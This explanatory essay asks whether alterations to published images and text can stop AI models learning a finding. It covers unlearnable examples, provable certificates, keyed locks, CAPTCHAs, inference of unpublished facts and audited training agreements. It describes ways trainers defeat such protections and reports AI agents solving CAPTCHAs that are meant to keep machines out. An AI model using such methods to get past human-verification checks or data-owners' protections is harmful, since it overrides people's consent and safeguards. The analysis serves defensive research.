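Protection for a face is most likely to fail because of a better recogniser or an unprotected photograph. If the protected item is a fact, such as a number, the protection may still work but no longer matter, because the model has learned the number from another source.

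### Encrypted files in storage

People who send encrypted messages face a similar problem. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, Andrew Regenscheid, a mathematician at the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, describes the threat of "harvest now, decrypt later". An eavesdropper can store messages they can't read and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt them. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) stresses that collecting the messages takes no codebreaking ability.

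Papers can be stored cheaply for decades. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of magnetic tape at $5.25 per terabyte and its life at more than 50 years. At one megabyte each, a million scientific papers would fit on about $5 worth of tape. The paper's estimates leave out the cost of intercepting encrypted messages, which can be large because someone has to tap a cable or persuade an internet provider to help, whereas a trainer can simply download a published paper.

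Cryptographers use a simple rule, named after Michele Mosca, to decide whether they are already too late:

$$x + y > z$$

Here *x* is how long the information must stay secret, *y* is how long it takes to move to better encryption, and *z* is how long until someone can break current encryption. If the inequality holds, some messages will become readable while they still matter. For example, if a hospital's records must stay private for 25 years and it needs two years to change its systems, a suitable quantum computer arriving within 27 years could expose some of those records too early. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite surveys in which experts gave roughly even odds that a quantum computer would break a widely used kind of encryption within 15 years.

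The rule also applies to protected papers if *z* is the time until a model gets past the protection. Suppose a finding stays dangerous for ten years and a journal takes two years to adopt a better tool. The last paper it releases with the old tool then needs that tool to hold until year twelve. Blockchains have the same problem as an updated Fawkes or Glaze. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, a blockchain's permanent public records stay exposed whatever algorithm the network adopts later.

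A trainer who learns to defeat a perturbation tool can defeat it for everyone who used it. An older way of encrypting web traffic has a similar weakness, because one private key unlocks every recorded conversation with a server. Newer methods limit the damage by creating a fresh key for each conversation, so an attacker has to break them one by one. Secret randomness for each user might do the same for perturbation tools, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem and expect that it would still fail against a trainer who waited.

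The most important difference is that encryption rests on a stated assumption. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (Alagic, Dang and colleagues, 2024) specifies a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel, and relates its security to the difficulty of a mathematical problem called Module Learning with Errors. In a simplified version, somebody picks two secret whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and publishes the results of many sums such as 3*a* + 5*b*, each with a small random error. The arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. Two exact sums would usually be enough to find *a* and *b*, but nobody knows a fast method, even for a quantum computer, when the sums contain errors and there are hundreds of secret numbers.

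Because the assumption is separate from any product, mathematicians can attack it for years before anyone relies on it. NIST put the candidates for its new standards through seven years of public analysis, which exposed weaknesses in some of them. The resulting standards rest on problems that researchers have studied for over three decades. This testing continues, and in 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack did not affect any production system.

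A stated assumption can still be false, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026 concern algorithms already in use. But people who rely on encryption know what would have to go wrong for it to fail. Cryptographers try to tell sound protections from fragile ones before release by letting anyone attack them for years.

Nobody has offered a comparable assumption for perturbations, and a plausible one is hard to imagine. Encryption keeps out an eavesdropper by giving the key only to the intended reader. The pharmacist and the trainer receive the same talvorine paper, and neither has a key. The protection has to depend on some difference between how people and models read, so its assumption would be something like "no model will ever read this page as well as a pharmacist does". Mathematicians can't relate that assumption to a well-studied problem, and AI developers are working to make it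 false.

### Working out what nobody published

Even if no model ever learns from a paper, one might work out the paper's result from other material. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested a simple form of this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document said which city it was. On a map, the distance from one known city places City 50337 on a circle, a second distance narrows it to two points, and a third picks out one of them.

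When asked to name the hidden cities, one of which was Paris, the model was right 56% of the time on average, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. It could also pick the typical food of the hidden city's country from a list that included neighbouring countries' dishes. GPT-4, a stronger model, did better on all four tasks that both models attempted.

The same could happen with talvorine. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives its melting point. One remaining document reports that the tablets kept their shape for six months at 40 °C, and another mentions that a batch melted in a van at 43 °C. A model that combines the two can infer that the melting point is between 40 and 43 °C.

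*Connecting the Dots* called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter for dangerous knowledge with the models of the time. It used purpose-built training data with about 5,000 statements per city, whereas real hints are few and scattered among irrelevant documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that a related ability, drawing conclusions from facts in the training data, improves steadily with model size, but that models struggle to chain several facts together.

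Models also draw false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and Guo (2025) tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that correct and false conclusions come from the same mechanism, which links ideas whether or not one causes the other. If a company's other tablets all melt at 60 °C, a model might wrongly infer that talvorine does too. A saboteur couldn't tell this from a correct inference without checking it.

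These experiments mostly concern what a model learns in training. Current models can also reason at length, run programs and search the web when someone asks a question, and this has quickly expanded what they can solve. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) described its research-level problems as "mostly unsolved" by the models available then. In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 research calculations in *TheoPhysEval* whose answers, to the best of their knowledge, were not publicly available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of about $2.30 each.

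One problem was to adapt a published calculation for a universe with five dimensions to one with four. An author of the original paper needed about a day to do this, and other experts would have needed several. Astra had to recognise the relevant theory from a terse question, derive the new equations and solve them numerically. Without web access, it solved 46 of the 50 problems, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. If they are right, publishers can't count on a specialised paper being too obscure for a model to learn.

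The team calls the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known method yields a new result, and none was an important open question. Some contributors had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. The team also ran each agent only once under each condition. Two open-weight models, which a hostile trainer could keep and modify, solved 27 and 21 problems with web access. The one problem that no agent solved required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it.

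Working backwards from published numbers can succeed, though. A US cryptographic standard from 2000 contained "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that its model found the source. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from a joke sentence scrambled by an employee, which had been the favourite theory. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and nobody knows how the agency chose among them.

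In all these cases, public material was enough to determine the answer or to check a guess. Results that follow from known methods, including many in mathematics and cryptography, are therefore the most exposed. A measurement is safer if nobody has published anything close to it, because a model can then only estimate the value.

Even a perfect protection can't stop a later model from working out the result independently, and neither can secrecy. If there is a 5% chance each year that some model does so, the result in a paper that nobody can ever learn from has a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years. But someone has to ask the model the right question, and Chandra and colleagues find that agents are still poor at choosing which questions are worth asking, which makes any hint from the publisher more valuable.

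## What could be guaranteed, and against whom

A publisher can't promise that no model will ever learn a finding, because a later model might infer it from other material. A narrower promise might hold, but the publisher has to specify which trainers it covers and what resources they have.

### What a promise has to specify

For the talvorine laboratory, a complete promise might read like this:

> Until the end of 2028, if a company has our paper and our protection tool, has no other document that gives talvorine's melting point, and spends no more than $10,000, it cannot train a model that answers questions about the melting point better than the same model trained without the paper.

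Each part of the sentence can change the answer. A chatbot developer, who wants the whole web and cares little about one number, will try less hard than a saboteur who wants only that number. A trainer with the protection tool can practise defeating it on other papers. A single forum post that gives the figure makes the protection irrelevant. The budget should include people's time as well as computing, since a trainer can hire someone to read the paper. Without an end date, the promise covers every future model. The comparison with a model trained without the paper also matters, because such a model may guess the melting point from similar medicines.

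Researchers rarely settle all of this. Zhang and colleagues' survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* grades protections for images on three scales: what the publisher knew about the trainer's model, which countermeasures the researchers tried, and how far they tested outside the laboratory. It finds that most researchers have tested their tools mainly against trainers who adapt little or not at all. The scales don't record the trainer's budget, the clean copies available, or how long the protection has to last.

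### A certificate for models near the publisher's own

Tests show only how well the trainers in the test did. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, wanted a mathematical limit on how well any trainer could do. They start from a quantity they call *True Learnability*:

$$\mathbf{L}(\Theta)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \Pr\big[f_{\theta}(x)=y\big]$$

Here Θ is the set of all parameters that training on the protected pictures might produce, and f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. True Learnability is the accuracy of the best of these classifiers on clean pictures x with labels y. If it is low, no method of training on the protected pictures can produce a classifier that is accurate on clean ones.

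Wang and colleagues say that nobody can compute this for an unknown set of parameters. Also, if Θ really contains every possible setting, it contains the parameters of a model trained on clean pictures, so the maximum is high whatever the publisher does to the data. In their own experiments, for example, they trained a classifier further on the test pictures and found parameters that got 99.55% of those pictures right. A useful limit therefore has to leave some parameters out, and its value depends on which ones.

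The guarantee covers models whose parameters are near those of a surrogate model. The publisher trains the surrogate on the protected pictures, makes 1,000 copies of it, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and measures the copies' accuracy on clean pictures. A few copies will do better than the surrogate by luck. The publisher then finds an accuracy that nearly all the copies stay below.

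This also limits models centred on a slightly different point. If the centre moves by a distance of at most η, at least a share q of the noisy copies around the new centre will stay below the accuracy found at this percentile of the original copies:

$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)$$

σ is the size of the noise, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations above the average into a percentile. Take q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Adding 1/0.8 = 1.25 gives 2.53, which is the 99.4th percentile. So if 99.4% of the original copies score below some accuracy, at least 90% of the copies around any centre within distance 1 do too. Wang and colleagues call this limit the certified *(q, η)-learnability* of the dataset. With these settings and a margin for sampling error, it was 13.72% for their own noise on CIFAR-10, where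 guessing gives 10%.

The certificate applies to any training method, as long as the parameters end up near those of the publisher's surrogate model, but ordinary training doesn't put them there. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the protected pictures in the usual way, its accuracy was 11.62%. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the clean training pictures raised that to 72.37%. Most of the gain came within a distance of 1 from the ordinary classifier, whereas the certificate covers a distance of 1 from the surrogate. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the surrogate, which the publisher had trained to tolerate noise, only from 10.68% to 12.98%. The certificate seems to hold for models near the surrogate, but a trainer has no reason to start from the publisher's model.

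Wang and colleagues argue that separately trained models fall in the region the certificate covers, because parameters from ten training runs typically differed by only about 0.01. But their classifier has about 11 million parameters, so differences of 0.01 in each add up to a distance of about 33 (0.01 × √11,000,000), far more than the permitted shift of 1.

They also correctly point out that the region has no edge, since random noise could in principle produce any parameters. But the limit then applies only to parameters drawn at random, and even then one draw in ten may exceed it. Training searches for the rare parameters that work well, so a limit on random ones is little evidence of what training will find.

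Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the work a first step and distinguish the trainers their certificate covers from "general" ones, who include almost all real attackers. Their noise also uses one pattern per class, the kind that orthogonal projection removes best.

They tried the certificate once on text, using a standard set of short film reviews and an older kind of language model. The certified limit was 61%, where guessing gives about 50%. In principle the method works with any score, so the laboratory could use it to limit the probability that a model answers "41 °C". But a surrogate that had learned to predict the paper's text would probably have learned the number too, and the limit would then be too high to be useful.

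### Raising the error that nobody can avoid

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to limit all classifiers at once by raising the Bayes error, as label noise does for chemical data. Imagine 100 data sheets that read exactly the same, 70 of them labelled "melts below 50 °C" and 30 labelled "does not". The best possible answer for such a sheet is "melts below 50 °C", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

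$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

p(y = c | x) is the probability that input x has label c.

Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them for each picture from the labels of pictures with similar features, as computed by a ResNet-18. If half the pictures most similar to a cat picture are labelled as dogs, the estimated error there is about one half. They then alter the pictures, within the usual limit of 8/255, to bring the features of different classes closer together. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated Bayes error from 5.65% to 24.53%.

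The theorem behind the method is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the alterations will not lower the *estimated* error, but it sets no upper limit on the accuracy trainers can reach. If the true Bayes error were 24.53%, no person or machine could label more than about 75% of the altered pictures correctly. But the alterations are meant to be too small for people to notice, so people who don't notice them will label the pictures as well as before. The method has therefore made the classes harder to tell apart in the features one network extracts, but not in the pictures themselves.

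The limit would also apply to accuracy on altered pictures, whereas a trainer wants a model that works on ordinary ones.

The experiments confirm that the method doesn't keep accuracy low for every trainer. Ordinary training on fully protected data gave 28.12% accuracy on clean pictures, but adversarial training on protected data gave 74.5%. Any accuracy limit that held for all training methods would have to be at least 74.5%.

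The method's most striking results come from mixed data:

| Training data (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|
| All pictures, unprotected | 95.12% |
| Half the pictures, unprotected | 91.16% |
| The same half, plus the other half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| The same half, plus the other half with Zhang and colleagues' noise | 69.68% |

The protected half of the data helped a little with the older noise, but with the new noise it lowered accuracy by more than 21 points for a trainer who didn't check the data.

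But a trainer who drops the protected half gets back to 91.16% accuracy. If the two halves come from different websites, the trainer can find the harmful one with little more than training with and without each source and comparing the results. A trainer who restored the protected half perfectly would reach about 95%. Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training but no method of cleaning the pictures, so it is unclear how close to 95% a real trainer would get. Even if cleaning fails, the publisher can withhold at most about 4 points of accuracy from a careful trainer.

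### What a reader can write down

Both methods try to keep models from learning to recognise classes of pictures. No general guarantee could cover a stated fact, such as a melting point, because anyone who can read it can retype it without the publisher's alterations. A trainer can therefore get round the protection on any readable paper by having somebody retype it.

The protection can still make the trainer pay someone to read the papers. If a reader charges $30 an hour and needs 20 minutes to write down a paper's main findings, one paper costs $10 and a million papers cost $10 million. A company that collects papers in bulk might well skip the protected ones, but $10 would hardly deter a saboteur who wants the talvorine paper. If text recognition can read the page, a program can copy it for much less.

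Dangerous papers may cost more to transcribe than this, because someone has to know which result matters, and an expert who recognises the danger may refuse or report the request. A typist could copy the whole paper without understanding it, but would also copy any protection in the wording, such as TextCloak's, though that protection would still not hide the melting point.

The argument is weaker for things that people can't put into words. Nobody can type out Mara's face, and photographing her picture on a screen may preserve some of the perturbation. The argument doesn't apply to noise in a table of measurements, but only because the pharmacist can't read the true value either.

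### Puzzles that only people can solve

One reply is that people and machines read differently, so a publisher might find a form of writing that only people can follow. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that, after a decade of changes in model design, models still respond to faint signals that people ignore, which partly supports this reply.

Websites have been testing the idea for more than twenty years with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that check that visitors are people, for example by asking them to type a line of distorted letters. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), a study of programs that solve these puzzles, cites two landmark papers. In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues proposed building such tests from problems that AI could not yet solve. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues described a general way to solve text CAPTCHAs.

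By 2026, CAPTCHAs with distorted letters no longer kept out the leading models. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four of the models transcribed the text correctly every time. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% over all ten kinds, which included sliding puzzle pieces into place and restoring scrambled pictures. The models were less reliable on cluttered pages and when the site also checked that their clicks and drags looked like a real attempt. Even the best model clicked icons in the right order only 55.5% of the time.

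Designers can still find new gaps between human and AI perception. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, made three-second videos of moving dots in which a word, an object or a walking figure appears only through motion. In the version with words, the dots that form the letters drift one way and the background dots drift the other, so a single frame looks like almost uniform speckle. Given six possible answers, people chose the right one 99.6% of the time. The best AI agent scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing.

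This is the best evidence that a page could be readable to people and not to machines. But Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose agents, which process web pages mostly as screenshots. A program built to track which dots move together might do far better. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a gap in current agents, and they do not claim that machines will never close it. Developers have already released stronger models than those tested.

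A website can tolerate a broken CAPTCHA because it can replace it the next day, and nobody gains anything by solving last year's puzzles. But if the laboratory published "41 °C" as drifting dots in 2026, the dots would have to stay unreadable to every video model for as long as the number mattered. In the meantime, any sighted pharmacist could watch the video and type out the number, while blind pharmacists could not read it.

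### Secret randomness and keys

Keeping part of a protection secret can also strengthen it. If a tool like Fawkes drew a secret random number for each user to determine the kind of alteration, practising on other people's altered pictures might not help a company recognise Mara.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the design of such a tool an open problem. One difficulty is that all the alterations have to fool the same recognisers, so they are likely to have features in common. Another is that a company could run the tool with thousands of random numbers and train its recogniser to resist the whole range of alterations. The secret helps only if the tool can make alterations so different from one another that a recogniser trained to resist some of them still can't resist the rest.

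A publisher can also use a secret to let chosen people undo the alteration. Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, alter each picture with a formula that anyone who has the key can reverse. In the simpler of their two versions, the program multiplies each colour value x by a number w and adds a number b:

$$x'=w\,x+b \qquad\text{and, with the key,}\qquad x=\frac{x'-b}{w}$$

Colour values run from 0 to 1. If x = 0.6, w = 1.01 and b = −0.01, the released value is wx + b = 0.596, and someone with the key can recover 0.6. Each class has its own w and b for every position in the picture, so the key for CIFAR-10 has 61,440 numbers. The program chooses them as it would choose error-minimising noise, so that a model learns the alteration instead of the picture.

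A ResNet-18 reached 12.38% accuracy on the locked pictures and 90.66% on the unlocked ones, compared with 91.60% on the originals. A key made for one locked copy of the dataset did not unlock another. Without the key, adversarial training reached 65.53% on this version of the lock and 71.78% on a more complicated one, well below the 84 to 86% it reached on older protections. Training designed around the form of the alteration did worse than ordinary adversarial training, so the lock resisted at least one trainer who knew how it worked.

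A few clean copies would be more dangerous. In the simple version, each position has only two unknowns, w and b. Two original pictures from the same class, together with their locked versions, would give two equations for each position. Anyone who had them could solve for w and b wherever the originals differ, apart from rounding errors, and use the values to unlock every other picture in that class.

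A key turns the protection into access control. The publisher must decide who gets the key, and one careless holder can release it to everyone. Zhang and colleagues also note in their survey that when a trusted person can reverse an alteration, key handling becomes part of the threat model. Encryption controls access better, because an encrypted file is useless without its key, while a determined trainer can still use locked pictures to build a classifier that is right about two thirds of the time. The lock's one advantage is that people without the key can look at the pictures. That might be useful to a photographer who wants to show work publicly and sell training rights. The talvorine laboratory would gain nothing, because anyone who can look at the paper can copy the number.

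### The four trainers compared

The table shows roughly what each type of protection can do against each of the four trainers. "Altered pictures" includes faces, artwork and ordinary photographs.

| Protection | Cooperative trainer | Careless trainer | Adaptive trainer | Future trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | Unnecessary, since a request is enough | Often works, but less well if the model is pretrained | Usually fails | Likely to fail as models change |
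| Altered text | Unnecessary | Can lower exam scores, but probably doesn't hide a stated fact | Fails for a stated fact | Fails for a stated fact |
| robots.txt or a canary string | Works for copies covered by the request | No effect | No effect, and may point to the paper | No effect on stored copies |
| Noise in measured values | Hides exact values, from honest users too | Hides exact values, but often not the trend | Fails if the trainer has another source | Exact values stay hidden unless another source appears |
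| Reversible alteration with a key | Works normally with the key | Worked on pictures in tests | Partly works, until the key leaks | Likely to fail as models change |
| Details withheld or under controlled access | Can use the data on agreed terms | Works | Works until someone leaks or repeats the measurements | Works until a leak, a new measurement or an independent derivation |

Most of the entries for future trainers are forecasts. The evidence behind them is strongest for faces, where researchers have tried old protections on newer models. Nobody has yet tested whether TextCloak still protects a text after ten years. The entries for controlled access assume that the details were never public, so they don't apply to anything already on the web.

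### Promises that a publisher could keep

A publisher could promise that nobody will get the finding into a model for less than a stated sum. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring unlearnable examples this way, by the extra data, computing and other effort a trainer needs to get a usable model. This measure is more informative than a single accuracy figure, and it would let publishers compare very different methods.

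Such a promise is hard to prove, though. If researchers defeat a protection for $50, the cost is at most $50, and someone else may do it for $5. A publisher can be more confident when the cost comes from work that nobody can skip. For example, if a dataset contains 5,000 unpublished measurements that cost $200 each, repeating them all would cost $1 million. Even then, a trainer might need only some of them, or might bribe someone who has access. Obtaining talvorine's published melting point requires only a minute of somebody's time.

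A publisher can more easily keep a promise of delay if it controls when the delay ends. The laboratory could withhold the melting point for two years while pharmacies introduce insulated boxes, then publish it in full. Outsiders might still measure it themselves, but they would need a sample and a reason to look. With a perturbation, the publisher can't set the end date, because the protection lasts only until somebody finds a way round it.

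An audited agreement among developers is the only promise that could cover a fact on an ordinary public page. The developers would agree to leave certain papers out of their training data, and an independent auditor would check that they did. This would cover the chatbots that most people use, but it would not bind a saboteur with an open-weight model.

An auditor cannot tell from a finished model's right or wrong answers whether it trained on the paper. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, and Zhang and colleagues review those for images. *Radioactive Data*, for example, describes making small changes to images before release so that models trained on them show a measurable trace. But the results are probabilistic, and duplicates or similar images from elsewhere can distort them.

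An auditor would do better to search the training data for the paper's canary string and for sentences that mention talvorine together with a temperature. If the auditor found the paper, the developer would have broken the agreement. If the auditor found only a forum post, the developer could remove it before training the next model, provided the agreement covered the fact as well as the paper.
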